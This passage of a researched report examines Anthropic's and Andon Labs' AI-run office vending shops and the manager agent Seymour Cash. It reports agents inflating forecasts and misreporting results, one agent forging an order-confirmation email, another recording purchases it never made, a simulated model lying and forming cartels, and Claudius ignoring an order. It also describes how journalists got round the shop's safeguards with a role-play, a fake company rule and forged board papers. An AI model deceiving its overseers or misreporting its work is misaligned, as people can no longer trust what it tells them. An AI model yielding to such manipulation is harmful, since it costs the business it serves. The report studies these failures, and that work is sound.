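| "EXECUTING IMMEDIATELY!" | "EXCELLENCE EXECUTION CONFIRMED!" | Research that had barely begun became an achievement |
| The idea "could generate $500+ monthly recurring with zero risk" | "$500+ monthly recurring with zero risk = EMPIRE TRANSFORMATION!" | The word "could" disappeared |
| A proposal will be ready within two hours | The two-hour timeline "shows our systematic excellence" | A promise became proof of good work |
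| No mention of other services | The partnership "scales across multiple premium services" | The manager added a forecast of its own |

The $500 had no visible basis. The agent was still looking up prices and discounts, and it gave no estimate of how many people wanted a membership. If the shop made a hypothetical $5 on each day pass, it would have to sell 100 passes a month to reach $500. "Zero risk" may have meant that customers would pay before the shop bought anything, but the agent did not say so.

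Even if the forecast was right, the sum was small. It would have supplied a tenth of the manager's quarterly revenue target, and the shop had once taken $408.75 in a day. If the $500 was revenue too, a 50 per cent margin would have left the shop $250 a month, which is useful for an office fridge but would hardly have transformed the business.

A manager could reasonably have told Claudius to spend two hours on the idea. It could also have asked how many people in the office wanted a gym membership and did not already have one. Andon Labs found that when its staff or well-meaning customers reminded an agent of its profit goal and told it to consider whether a plan was feasible, the agent's priorities improved. The manager was well placed to give such reminders, but here it amplified the forecast by treating it as settled before the research was done.

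Andon Labs does not say whether the proposal arrived or whether the shop sold any memberships. The exchange may have cost only the money spent generating the text.

### Four continents and an "infinite pipeline"

Staff sometimes woke up to find that Claudius and its manager, Seymour Cash, had been chatting all night. Anthropic printed part of one conversation in its December report. In it, Cash announced "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" and summed up the agents' progress as "$0 → $527+infinite pipeline across 4 continents!" Claudius called this "the absolute pinnacle of achievement", repeated the figures under the heading "ULTIMATE COMPLETION METRICS", and added a count of its notes.

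Some of these figures could be checked against the shop's records, and others could not.

| Figure | What could confirm it | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours 47 minutes | Times of the Slack messages | Some chats went on all night; nobody has confirmed this length |
| $527 | Sales and account records | No matching record is public |
| 27 notes | The agents' saved notes | The notes are not public |
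| 4 continents | Locations of shops, customers or suppliers | By December 2025 the shops were on two continents |
| "Infinite pipeline" | Nothing | It cannot be true |

The $527 is believable, since the shop had taken more than $400 on another day, but it could mean sales, payments received or the value of orders that customers had discussed. A pipeline is the set of deals a company hopes to close, which for a small shop is usually a short list. The four continents might be where the suppliers were or where the agents hoped to sell, but the shops themselves were not on four continents.

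In this exchange the manager gave the figures first and Claudius enlarged them, the reverse of what happened with the gym cards. Claudius turned the manager's "4 continents" into "Local → 4 continents transcendent". It also credited the manager with two phrases that do not appear in the printed part of the manager's message, including "Ultimate final achievement beyond all existence!" Anthropic may have cut those lines, or Claudius may have made them up. The earlier messages from that night are not public, so we cannot know which agent first mentioned four continents.

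The 27 notes could have done more harm than the messages, because Claudius relied on its notes to remember past business. If it recorded an infinite pipeline next to a real sales figure, it might later have read both as facts. Anthropic does not report any decision that went wrong for this reason.

Neither message contains a task, question or decision, and both agents write as if the conversation is over. Claudius introduces its reply as "the ultimate final response and conclusion". The software may have made it hard for them to stop. In the Vending-Bench simulation, an agent that replied without using a tool received an automatic reminder to continue its mission. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that this repetitive input might be one reason the agents derailed. The shop originally ran on nearly the same code, but neither company has said whether the agents still received these reminders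 in phase two.

### The "nuclear payment" crisis

The manager could also escalate without help from Claudius. At one point customers were asking for refunds, which Andon Labs' staff paid by hand, and the staff did not respond for some time. Andon Labs published part of the manager's reasoning, the text a model produces while working out what to do.

The excerpt shows that task number 442 was blocked and that more than 30 minutes had passed without a reply. At 7.09 in the evening, a half-hour wait for a reply from a small company is not unusual. The manager nevertheless described the lack of response as "VERIFIED permanent" and payment processing as impossible to restore. It then declared "payment system annihilated", "customer operations destroyed" and "empire foundation eliminated".

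None of that followed from a late reply, because the staff could still pay the refunds once they saw the messages. A useful response would have been to tell the customers their money would be late, then wait or try to reach someone another way. The printed reasoning contains no such plan, though Andon Labs shortened it and the manager may have written to customers separately.

According to Andon Labs, this was one of many similar passages from the same perceived crisis. The manager also created many "practically meaningless notes and tasks" in the same language. These could have prolonged the episode, because an agent that rereads its own alarmed notes treats them as new evidence of an emergency.

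Earlier agents had reacted similarly to silence. Petersson told Latent Space about a Vending-Bench run in which an agent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close its business and save its remaining money. The simulation had no way to close a business, so it kept charging the agent a daily fee of $2. The agent reported this to the FBI as cybercrime. The simulation wasn't programmed to send a reply from the FBI, and as the silence continued, the agent's messages became more existential and included urgent warnings in capital letters.

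Backlund recalled in the Cognitive Revolution interview that a Claude agent in the same simulation threatened a supplier with an "ultimate thermonuclear small claims court filing". The agents in that simulation worked alone and had no instructions to build an empire. So the manager's prompt, which probably supplied the word "empire", is less likely to explain the nuclear language and the sense of catastrophe.

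### How the language grew

Andon Labs found that many of the models it tested tended to use grandiose language, and says this seemed to increase over time. A model would react to its own earlier text or to another model's message, each time in more grandiose language. The exaggeration was often greatest when agents wrote to each other. In the deployment with a CEO, the agents were consistently wordier and less professional with each other than with customers.

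One likely reason is that customers give Claudius something new and specific to answer, such as where their crisps are. A manager that replies "EXCELLENCE EXECUTION CONFIRMED!" gives it little except a tone to match. Petersson suspects that when the agents chat with each other at length, they are also drawn back towards their training as helpful assistants.

Andon Labs identified two practical dangers. In extreme cases, the agents came to see their situation as so urgent that they stopped using their tools efficiently. The "nuclear payment" crisis, which produced many useless tasks, is a fair example. The language also made serious misunderstandings more likely. If Claudius had taken "customer operations destroyed" literally, it might have cancelled every open order. Andon Labs does not report that this happened. It also saw no model try to seize power in a way that matched its talk of empires.

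The company gives no figures for how many conversations escalated, how quickly they did so or how much work the agents failed to do as a result. Its staff could read the messages and had good reason to notice the pattern, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the agents' time it took up.

A later analysis gives a little more support. Petersson told Latent Space that Andon Labs had once converted all the agents' messages into embeddings, lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The messages formed groups, which a language model labeled. One label included words such as "religious", "existential" and "transcendence", and the messages in that group were full of glitter emojis.

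The messages formed their own group, which suggests that the staff were not just remembering a couple of odd nights. But Petersson described the analysis from memory and did not say how many messages the group contained, so it may have been small. Backlund complained that the agents had spent the night sending each other "infinite emojis" and using up tokens, the units of text that determine what a model costs to run.

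### The comparison with "spiritual bliss"

In a footnote to the "eternal transcendence" messages, Anthropic points readers to the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, a kind of conversation that the Claude 4 models tend to drift into from many different starting points. Anthropic had already described this pattern in the models' system card, the document that sets out its tests of them.

In the main test, Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4, a larger model than the Sonnet models that ran the shop, and gave them open-ended instructions such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They then began to thank each other lavishly and use spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emojis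 or blank space that stood for silence.

Anthropic counted words and emojis in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, about 96 times per conversation on average. "Eternal" appeared in all but one, about 54 times on average. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, the interviewer, Jake Eaton, says more plainly that the two Claudes seem to converge through "some sort of feedback loop". Andon Labs gives a similar account of how the shop's agents raised each other's tone.

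The vocabulary overlaps too. The short exchange between Claudius and Seymour Cash includes "eternal", "perfect" and "recognition", which are among the twelve words in Anthropic's count. The manager's message also contains the glowing star emoji, which appeared in 57 per cent of the test conversations. But the shop's agents used mystical language to celebrate a business. They were talking about revenue, markets and documentation, and the published messages do not mention consciousness.

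The figure of 90 to 100 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how often the shop's agents would drift. They had jobs, customers and tools, while the copies of Opus had been told to do whatever they liked. The system card also describes automated safety tests that are a closer match, because they gave the model a particular task or role. In those tests, it entered the blissful state within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of interactions, so a job made the drift less common but did not prevent it. Even this figure comes from a different model and setting, and Anthropic has not published a rate for the shop.

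When Anthropic let the two copies of Opus end their conversation at any point, the copies stopped after about seven turns on average. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other warmly, but they usually stopped before the spiritual stage. If the shop's agents had no easy way to end a conversation, giving them one might have prevented some of the overnight chats. Neither company reports trying this.

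Anthropic instead used what it calls "more aggressive prompting", which eventually solved some of the manager's problems, including its all-night rambling about spiritual matters. Anthropic has not published the new instructions, the date of the change, or the number of such conversations before and after it. The switch to Sonnet 4.5 may also have helped.

Stopping the overnight chats would not by itself have fixed the gym proposal, which the agents discussed in a short exchange about ordinary business. Even without the capital letters and talk of empires, the manager would have accepted a $500 forecast that nobody had calculated.

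### False statements about orders and payments

The claims the manager endorsed in these exchanges were mostly forecasts and boasts. A false statement about an order can do more direct harm, because a customer may wait for goods that nobody has bought. No published case shows the manager catching or repeating a false statement by Claudius about an order, payment or delivery.

Andon Labs says the agents at its machines sometimes gave customers false information about special orders. Sometimes the correct information no longer fitted in the agent's context window, and sometimes the agent failed to check with a tool. It usually apologised and corrected itself when someone pointed out the mistake.

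Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution about one agent that went further. It would say an order was on its way when it had not yet contacted the supplier. When Andon Labs' staff challenged it and asked for the order confirmation, the agent sent itself an email made to look like one and forwarded it to them as proof. Backlund did not say which machine this was or whether the agent had a manager. In his account, people uncovered the false claim, and no other agent played a part.

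Seymour Cash might have been able to catch this kind of error. In phase two Claudius had customer relationship software, which tracked customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries. A manager with access to it could have compared "your order is on its way" with the record of what the shop had ordered. Neither company says whether the manager had that access, or whether anyone had told it to make such checks.

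The lack of a published case is weak evidence that none occurred. Andon Labs used separate monitoring agents to look for misbehaviour, but showed them only short stretches of messages to save money. It acknowledges that they often could not tell whether an agent was telling the truth. It also had a reasoning model occasionally review longer stretches of the logs. A false delivery date that the manager politely accepted would have looked like routine business, so it would have been much easier to miss than a night of messages about eternal transcendence.

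## False claims about who was in charge: the naming vote and the forged board papers

Seymour Cash could refuse a discount only as long as Claudius accepted Seymour as the CEO. At least twice, people gave Claudius false information about who held that job. Anthropic's staff did so during a vote to name the manager, before the manager started work. In late 2025, a Wall Street Journal reporter did so with forged papers from a board of directors.

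### The vote to name the manager

Andon Labs had no name for its new CEO agent, so it asked Claudius to hold an election on Slack. Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, told Latent Space that the thread ran to hundreds of messages and left Claudius badly confused.

One customer wanted to call the manager Jimmy Apples. He persuaded Claudius that he was in touch with Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and that Cook had agreed every Apple employee was voting for the name. Claudius gave the suggestion 164,000 votes and, as Petersson remembers it, called this "revolutionary for democracy". In Petersson's earlier account, given to The Cognitive Revolution in August 2025, the customer claimed to be a friend of Cook's, and the number of votes was the same.

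Claudius could have rejected those votes without detecting a lie. Even if Cook had said this, Apple's staff had no reason to vote on the name of an agent in Anthropic's office, and one person could not vote for all of them. The total should also have looked odd. At the end of August, Andon Labs counted a little over 500 users across its seven vending machines, so a single customer had added about 300 times as many votes as the machines had users.

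Axel Backlund thought the case was unusual because the trick took only about two messages, and Claudius normally resisted attempts that short.

A more modest claim, about a vote on the CEO's name, did more damage. According to Anthropic, an employee named Mihir suggested the name "Big Dawg", and a colleague told Claudius that their entire part of the organisation had voted for it. Claudius believed this without any evidence. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius seems to have confused choosing a name for the CEO with choosing the CEO, and it announced that Mihir had won the job. Anthropic says the people overseeing the project had to take back control and give it to Seymour Cash, the agent they had already chosen.

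Petersson told Latent Space about a man who convinced Claudius that the naming vote was to choose the CEO, and that he was the best candidate. The man got his friends to vote for him, became CEO and resigned the next day. Claudius then had to carry on with the vote, and Petersson could not remember how it arrived at the name Seymour Cash.

Petersson did not name the man, but he was very probably Mihir. The two accounts differ on how the confusion began. In Anthropic's version, Claudius confused the name with the job after a colleague's joke, while in Petersson's the candidate deliberately changed the question. The endings also differ, but both could be true if the overseers asked Mihir to step down and he announced it as a resignation. Anthropic's account is probably more reliable on the details, since it is a written report and Petersson was speaking from memory in 2026. Neither company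 has published the thread.

Claudius does not notice its own mistake in either account. In one, the overseers end Mihir's term, so the shop needs people outside it to put things right, and in the other he resigns, so it depends on the goodwill of the man who had won.

Mihir's day in charge may have had little practical effect, and nobody describes any decision he made. Andon Labs and Anthropic built the manager and gave it its tools, and Claudius could not transfer those tools to a human by making an announcement. But Claudius could choose whose instructions to follow. If it had started asking Mihir to approve discounts, he could have approved every one, including his own.

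Andon Labs' August safety report mentions a similar case at one of its machines, where an agent created its own board of directors and appointed a trusted customer as chairman. Andon Labs does not identify the agent or say what the chairman did, so this may not have been Claudius. In the newsroom case a few months later, a customer invented the board.

### Two versions of the newsroom shop

By the autumn of 2025, Anthropic's staff had been trying to trick Claudius for months, and the novelty was wearing off. The company therefore lent a shop to the Wall Street Journal to test the setups from both phases in a hostile environment that Anthropic did not control.

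Joanna Stern described the result in The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). The shop was a cabinet with a large fridge attached and a touch screen for payment. It had no sensors or door locks, so the agents knew the stock only from what people recorded. Stern loaded and logged the goods, and customers selected each item on the screen when they paid. Claudius started with $1,000.

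The differences between the two versions matter because the best-known losses happened before the manager arrived.

| | Without a manager | With Seymour Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Time in the newsroom | About one week | About two weeks |
| Purchases | A human had to approve each one | Claudius could place orders of up to $80 by itself |
| What made everything free | A role-play, then a fake company rule | Forged board papers |
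| Reported loss | More than $1,000 | No separate figure |

### The week without a manager

Claudius was strict while only a handful of people were using the Slack channel. It wrote, "I will not be ordering PlayStation 5s under any conditions." It also refused to stock cigarettes because of age limits and licensing, and it had doubts about stocking underwear.

The newspaper then opened the channel to dozens more journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, tried to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in the basement of Moscow State University. After hours of conversation and more than 140 messages, Claudius accepted the role. It then announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", with everything in the machine free from noon to 2pm on Monday, and presented it as an experiment in how people behave when goods have no price.

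Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, turned the temporary giveaway into a lasting one. He told Claudius that it had broken a Wall Street Journal rule, which was fake, about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero, though even a real privacy rule would have given it no reason to change its prices.

Around the same time, Claudius agreed to buy a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live betta fish and several bottles of wine. It gave them all away, and by then it was more than $1,000 in the red. The article's headline gives the loss as only "hundreds of dollars", perhaps because the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

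Claudius could not have bought these things alone, because this version required a human to approve purchases. Stern was that human, so she presumably approved them. Human confirmation had stopped the sale of MacBooks for $5 at another of Andon Labs' machines, but Stern was a much weaker check in the newsroom because she was a journalist who wanted to find out what the agent would do. The lack of an AI manager therefore only partly explains the losses.

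Claudius also made things up. Stern once found a colleague searching beside the machine for cash that Claudius claimed to have left there for her.

Seymour Cash was not yet there when Claudius bought the PlayStation, but some retellings combine the two versions. The PlayStation would also have cost far more than the $80 that Claudius could later spend by itself. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* presents the loss of more than $1,000 as the result of all three weeks, then adds that even an AI supervisor could not prevent the chaos, so a reader could easily conclude that the manager approved the purchase. Stern's article also makes this mistake easy, because it opens with the PlayStation and the fish and introduces both agents before it explains that there were two versions.

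### The manager ends the giveaway

Seymour Cash started well. In the agents' private chat, it wrote, "I've stopped the free promotion," and added that it now had to wait for sales and monitor revenue. Claudius went back to rejecting requests for lower prices and special stock.

This is the clearest published example of the manager correcting a mistake in the shop. The shop had been giving things away, and the manager reported that it had ended the giveaways. Anthropic's totals show that the manager refused many requests, but not what those requests were.

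It is harder to say how much credit the manager deserves for the discipline that followed. Claudius had moved to a newer model at the same time. It had also been strict at the start of the previous version, without a manager, until the journalists wore it down. Stern says the new arrangement worked "for a while", which cannot have been more than about two weeks.

### The forged board papers

Long then tried again by showing Claudius a PDF that supposedly proved the shop was a public-benefit corporation registered in Delaware. This type of company commits to a stated public purpose as well as to making money. The purpose in Long's document included "fun, joy and excitement" among the newspaper's employees.

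She also forged the notes of a board meeting, with people from the Slack channel as board members. According to the notes, the board had suspended Seymour Cash's "approval authorities" and temporarily halted "all for-profit vending activities". Stern thought the document looked very official and an AI had obviously written it.

Long's PDF gave the shop a new goal, under which free snacks could count as success, and the notes removed the agent that could refuse them. A customer who asks for a discount leaves the decision to the manager, which can grant one request and still refuse the next. But anyone who accepted Long's papers had no reason to bring the manager any more requests.

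At first, Claudius suspected the board papers were forged. It told the manager that Long had posted "what appear to be fabricated board meeting notes" and listed the main claims: that the board had met at noon that day and suspended the manager's authority, that there was a compliance investigation involving outside lawyers, and that there was an allegation about an unauthorised facility. Claudius concluded, "This appears to be a fraud attempt to usurp your authority as CEO."

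Claudius was right on every important point. It separated what Long had claimed from what it believed, identified her purpose and took the matter to the manager before acting. During the naming vote, before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, Claudius had accepted 164,000 imaginary voters with delight, but this time it recognised a more carefully prepared fraud.

The manager replied that Claudius should demand that Long get "Rob, Ashley, Caitlin OR Joanna" to confirm on the record that the meeting had happened. If she could not, Claudius should publicly call the notes a fabrication. "My CEO authority stands until proven otherwise," the manager wrote. It also told Claudius not to accept any instructions based on the notes unless an actual board member verified them.

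This was a sensible order. It made Long prove her claim, kept the existing rules in force in the meantime, and told Claudius what to do if no proof came. A manager that always responded to doubtful claims this way would have prevented many of the shop's earlier problems. For example, when a customer claimed that Anthropic's agents had promised a discount, Claudius could have asked for the message promising it.

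The order still had a weakness in its choice of witnesses. The forged notes named people in the Slack channel as board members, and the manager asked four people there for confirmation. It probably took their names from the notes, which would mean it used the document it suspected to choose who could vouch for that document. One confirmation was enough, and all four were probably journalists in a newsroom where several people were trying to break the shop. "Rob" was presumably Rob Barry, who had already invented one rule to get free goods.

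The manager also seems to have accepted that the shop had a board, and questioned only whether it had met. Andon Labs, which set up the business, would have known that there was no board. An agent in financial trouble at another machine had written to Andon Labs for guidance, so it would have been natural for the manager to do the same. Stern does not mention the manager or the shopkeeper trying this.

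The manager should not have resisted every attempt to replace it either, because a CEO agent has to step down when the people who really control it tell it to. Andon Labs credited its agents with never having refused maintenance or a shutdown. The manager needed to tell the people in control apart from a customer with a forged PDF. It could have done so by asking Andon Labs directly, which would not have made it harder to remove.

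### The messages nobody has published

The printed exchange stops with the manager still in charge. Stern then writes that the manager went into a "tailspin", talked things through with Claudius and accepted the coup, and that everything was free again.

The turning point therefore came in a conversation that the public cannot read. To Vima's republished text omits even the printed messages, so anyone who has read only that version would not know that Claudius had identified the fraud. Both agents questioned the forged resolution, and the manager demanded proof, so The Decoder is wrong to say that they accepted it "without question".

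The missing messages could contain quite different mistakes. One of the four journalists may have confirmed the meeting as a joke, in which case the manager followed its own test, but the test failed because it had picked unreliable witnesses. Or Long, who had already sent more than 140 messages, may have kept producing documents and arguments, which Claudius passed on until they seemed convincing.

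It is also possible that nobody confirmed anything and the agents talked themselves out of their original view. Stern's wording suggests this, since she mentions only a conversation with Claudius between the manager's order and its surrender. But she was summarising and may have left out messages from the journalists.

She also doesn't say which agent changed its mind first. If Claudius came to believe in the board and then persuaded the manager, the manager approved the shopkeeper's error. If the manager gave in while Claudius still thought the notes were fake, the error began with the manager. A few lines of the chat from just before the manager gave in would probably show which happened, but neither Anthropic nor the newspaper, which could read the chat at the time, has published them.

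Under the notes, only "for-profit" vending had to stop, so the agents did not have to give everything away. They could have sold the snacks at cost and recovered what the shop had paid, or closed the shop until the board met again and kept the stock. Setting prices to zero lost more money than either option. Stern does not say which agent set the prices or whether the agents discussed any alternative.

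Both agents had seen the error, so a shared blind spot doesn't fully explain the failure. Claudius's warning and the manager's instructions were both in the private channel the two kept using, and the manager had written down exactly what evidence it would need before giving up its authority. It then either accepted very poor evidence or stopped asking for any.

The manager's order set no deadline for Long to produce a witness, so Claudius had no fixed moment at which to declare the notes fake. This may have made the order easier to abandon. The manager could have said that the matter was closed unless Andon Labs said otherwise, and gone back to monitoring revenue. Instead, the two agents kept discussing it.

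Accepting the forged papers hurt the shop more than an ordinary bad approval, such as a refund that benefited one customer. It brought back the free promotion the manager had ended, and every customer could again take anything in the machine without paying. Stern does not report how much this second giveaway cost. She describes the business as bankrupt by the end of the three weeks, but that covers both versions.

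### What Anthropic and Andon Labs said afterwards

Anthropic and Andon Labs told The Wall Street Journal that Claudius might have unravelled because its context window had filled up. They said the model could more easily lose track of its goals, priorities and guardrails as instructions, conversations and past business accumulated. Anthropic's Logan Graham added that the model in the experiment had fewer guardrails than the models Anthropic offers to Claude's users. Stern does not report a separate explanation for the manager's surrender.

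Anthropic says in its December report that it added no new defences in either phase against jailbreaks, which are messages designed to make a model break its rules.

Stern considered the test a complete disaster, but Graham did not. He called the journalists the "most eloquent red teamers that I've ever seen" (red teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses). He told her that earlier models would have done far worse and that Anthropic could fix everything that broke.

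## What reduced the losses, and how the manager worked in 2026

The newsroom shop was bankrupt at the end of its three weeks, but Anthropic reported that by December 2025 the shops in its own offices had mostly stopped having weeks in which they lost money. The manager, Seymour Cash, was working during this recovery but may not deserve the credit, because Anthropic and Andon Labs made many other changes in the same months. Several of those changes dealt directly with mistakes that had cost Claudius money.

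### New tools and procedures

Anthropic gave Claudius new tools, made it follow fixed procedures and rewrote its instructions.

| Change | Mistake it could prevent | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius can always see what it paid for its stock | Selling an item for less than it cost | Claudius can compare the cost with the price before it agrees to a sale |
| Claudius must research price and delivery before it quotes | Quoting too low a price or too early a date | Suppliers' figures take the place of guesses |
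| Software for customer records | Losing track of an order | Claudius can look the order up after the conversation has dropped out of its context window |
| Links for collecting payment | Buying goods for a customer who never pays | Claudius can wait for the money before it orders |
| Stricter instructions | Giving discounts to anyone who asks | Claudius has a clear reason to refuse |

Seeing the purchase cost helped with goods already on the shelf. If a customer offered $50 for a tungsten cube that had cost $60, Claudius could see that the sale would lose $10. In phase one, it might have agreed without looking up the cost.

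Claudius had no such figure for an item it had not yet bought. Anthropic therefore prompted it to use its research tools to check the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. A web browser let it check suppliers' sites directly. Prices tended to go up and waits got longer, but the quotes were more realistic.

Anthropic ranks these forced procedures among the changes that helped most, and says it had rediscovered that "bureaucracy matters". The pricing procedure made Claudius find out something it did not know, such as a supplier's price. Asking the manager for approval was also a kind of bureaucracy, but Claudius only had to send a message, and the manager could reply without looking anything up.

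The tools could also prevent losses that the manager never heard about. The manager could refuse a bad price only if Claudius asked first, but with the tools Claudius could see the purchase cost in every sale from stock. Claudius could still ignore that cost, so a customer with a sad enough story might have persuaded it to sell the cube for $50.

### Newer models, new shops and tired customers

The newer models in phase two could have helped with almost any of the errors, for example by keeping track of a long order or noticing that a customer's story made no sense.

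Andon Labs' simulated vending business shows how much the choice of model can matter. The company's founders told Latent Space that they use the same simple setup for every model, so differences in the results come mostly from the models. Novak (2026), in *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well in the simulation, but the later Opus 4.8 did worse after Anthropic removed training that focused on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents. The next model, Opus 5, earned more than any other model Andon Labs had tested, and scammers could not trick it into handing over money.

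These models are larger and newer than the ones in the office shop, and simulated customers are easier to deal with than Anthropic's staff. The results therefore do not measure how much the shop gained from the move to Sonnet 4.5. They do show that changing the model can make a vending business more or less profitable even if its management stays the same. Opus 5 also lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds, so some of its extra profit came from conduct that no office shop should copy.

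Anthropic's staff also grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which would reduce discounts even if Claudius were as easy to persuade as before. For example, if Claudius gave in to half of all attempts, a drop from 100 attempts a month to 20 would cut discounts from 50 to ten. That 80 per cent fall would match the one Anthropic reported after the manager arrived, without any improvement in either agent. Anthropic says staff mostly moved on to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below the market price.

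New locations could make the accounts look better without preventing any particular mistake. Anthropic's profit chart combines all the shops. If a new shop in New York made $100 a week while the original San Francisco shop still lost $50, the chart would show a profit of $50, even though Claudius was handling orders in San Francisco no better than before.

### Why the accounts cannot isolate the manager's effect

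Comparing profits before and after the manager's arrival gives only the combined result of everything that changed:

**Change in profit = effect of the manager + effect of everything else**

Suppose the shop went from losing $100 a week to making $100, an improvement of $200. The accounts would look the same whether the other changes added $150 a week and the manager added $50, or the other changes added $300 and the manager cost the shop $100.

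On 28 August 2025, Andon Labs wrote that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened. The manager had probably been working for months by then, so its arrival did not quickly make the shop profitable. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, and the shop cannot have switched to it much earlier. These dates are weak evidence that later changes mattered more than the manager did, but the manager may also have become useful once it had a better model or better instructions.

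Anthropic's accounts differ in emphasis. Its written report says the shop may have made money in spite of the manager, and that pressure from above "might even have been a hindrance". In Learning Library's transcript of the company's video, a speaker says the business stabilised after the introduction of "the new agents" and changes to their underlying architecture. The speaker says these changes seem to have reduced some of the losses, and that the shop made "a modest amount of money" in the second part of the experiment. The video then suggests that Claude as CEO and Claude as store manager were "just too similar".

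The two accounts are compatible if the agent that helped was Clothius, the merchandise agent. But the video never mentions Clothius and names only one new agent, the manager Seymour Cash, so a viewer could easily think the manager had rescued the business.

The written report is more explicit about the manager and gives some evidence, including its eight approvals for every refusal. The report suggests that the manager may have been a hindrance, but Anthropic has no figures for the same shop in the same months without a manager, which weakens both this suggestion and any claim that the manager helped. Anthropic could have switched the manager off in randomly chosen weeks, or given a manager to the New York shop and none to the London one. Neither company reports trying either method.

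Only one of Andon Labs' deployments had a CEO, so the others could provide another comparison. If the machines without a CEO also became profitable that autumn, the manager was probably not the main cause. Andon Labs has not published those results, and they would need careful interpretation because the machines had different customers and did not all run on the same model.

### Clothius, a second agent with its own job

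Clothius, another Claude agent in the experiment, offers a rough comparison with the manager. Many of its products made a decent profit, and Anthropic considered it a more successful addition than the manager, partly because its role was clearly separate from Claudius's.

Clothius took over some of Claudius's work, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drinks. The manager added work, because Claudius had to report to it, ask for its approval and answer its messages, sometimes all night.

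Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes, the product behind several of Claudius's worst losses. Anthropic says this became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave the logos itself. People therefore deserve part of the credit. Anthropic does not say whether the shop's profit accounts for the machine's cost.

Clothius also had an easier job. It sold things that staff wanted and could hardly buy elsewhere, such as Anthropic-branded stress balls. Seymour Cash, the manager, had nothing to sell, and much of its job was to refuse requests. Clothius's success suggests that adding a second Claude agent was not a mistake in itself. It is harder to say whether a more distinct role would have made Seymour Cash any stricter, because Anthropic never gave Clothius the job of refusing Claudius's requests.

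### Reminders from people

Andon Labs found that people's reminders about profit could do what it had hoped the manager would do.

Its main example is the $1 Happy Hour. The offer included special orders, and the agent accepted one for a Tesla Cybertruck. It called this a "LEGENDARY business impact". When somebody asked whether the Happy Hour made financial sense, the agent calculated that the goods would cost about $493,345 and bring in $40. It wrote to Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

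The agent could evidently have done this calculation all along, but it didn't while customers were sending orders and praise. A simple question was enough to prompt it.

The reminder did not correct every mistake. In the same message to Andon Labs, the agent listed $1,000 from a customer as a "major cash injection", although the customer had paid with store credit the agent had just given him. Asking only about the cost of the goods would not have corrected this mistake.

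Seymour Cash also reminded Claudius about money through its revenue targets and its rule on margins. Those reminders were general, whereas the person in the Happy Hour case asked about one particular plan. That may be why the person's question worked better, but Andon Labs did not compare the two kinds of reminder. It based its finding on its staff's experience and did not report how often reminders succeeded.

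Human help is another reason to be careful about crediting the manager with the later profit. Anthropic says all three agents still needed a lot of support in December, including help getting out of awkward situations with customers. When a colleague stopped the onion contract or the hiring of a guard, the shop avoided a possible loss even though neither agent had spotted the problem.

### A different division of work in 2026

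The office shop kept running after Anthropic's December report, and in spring 2026 it was still operating autonomously at the company's headquarters, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. In June, Petersson said that after six months the vending machine was doing so well that it became "a bit boring", and that he doubted humans could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

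Petersson gave no sales or profit figures, and he runs a company that builds such agents. The machine may also have become boring partly because staff had stopped trying to trick it. Still, his remarks are consistent with Anthropic's account that the shop had stopped losing money in most weeks.

Backlund gave the most recent detailed description of Seymour Cash in the 2026 interview with Latent Space. By then the agents were running on the latest Sonnet model and had separate jobs. Seymour Cash handled new projects, and Claudius dealt with customers' daily requests. If Seymour Cash wanted to sell a mystery box, for instance, it would run the whole project itself. Backlund did not make clear whether the agents had chosen this division themselves or Andon Labs had imposed it.

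He also said that Claudius had become better at not quoting prices that were too low, so it needed less supervision from the manager. This is good for the shop, but it doesn't show that the manager had become better at supervising. The manager now seems to spend more time on its own work, much as Clothius did in 2025. Backlund gave no new figures for approvals and refusals, so Seymour Cash may still grant most requests for leniency but receive fewer of them.

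Andon Labs has kept the idea of a CEO in its other businesses. According to Lichtenberg, each business has a lead agent, and the agents under it do different jobs, such as purchasing, logistics and customer communication.

Newer agents still struggled when they had too much work at once. Before a conference in June, Andon Labs let about 25 Fortune journalists give orders to an agent called Vendo. It lost track of several orders and recorded that it had obtained items when it hadn't. It then bought everything in a rush the night before the event. False notes like these would make the customer records that Claudius received in phase two unreliable, because an agent that looked up an order would find the wrong information.

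Vendo did better against a forged letter. One Fortune editor used Claude to write it on hotel letterhead, with the names of senior Fortune staff, and told Vendo to treat the request as officially approved, but Vendo refused. This was a single attempt, far less persistent than the campaign in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, so it is only slight evidence that the agents had become harder to fool.

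### An order that Claudius read too late

The new division of work created a problem because both agents could now buy things. Backlund told Latent Space that a couple of weeks before the interview, the two agents were trying to decide which of them should make a purchase. Both could order from sites such as Amazon through a web browser.

Seymour Cash told Claudius not to buy the item, saying that it would buy it itself and had "full control of this situation". But Claudius had already begun to check out and did not read the message in time. It completed the order and cheerfully announced this directly below the manager's instruction. The manager replied that this was the third time Claudius had failed to follow its orders, and that they would have to talk about Claudius's job later. Petersson said he and Backlund had half expected the manager to fire Claudius.

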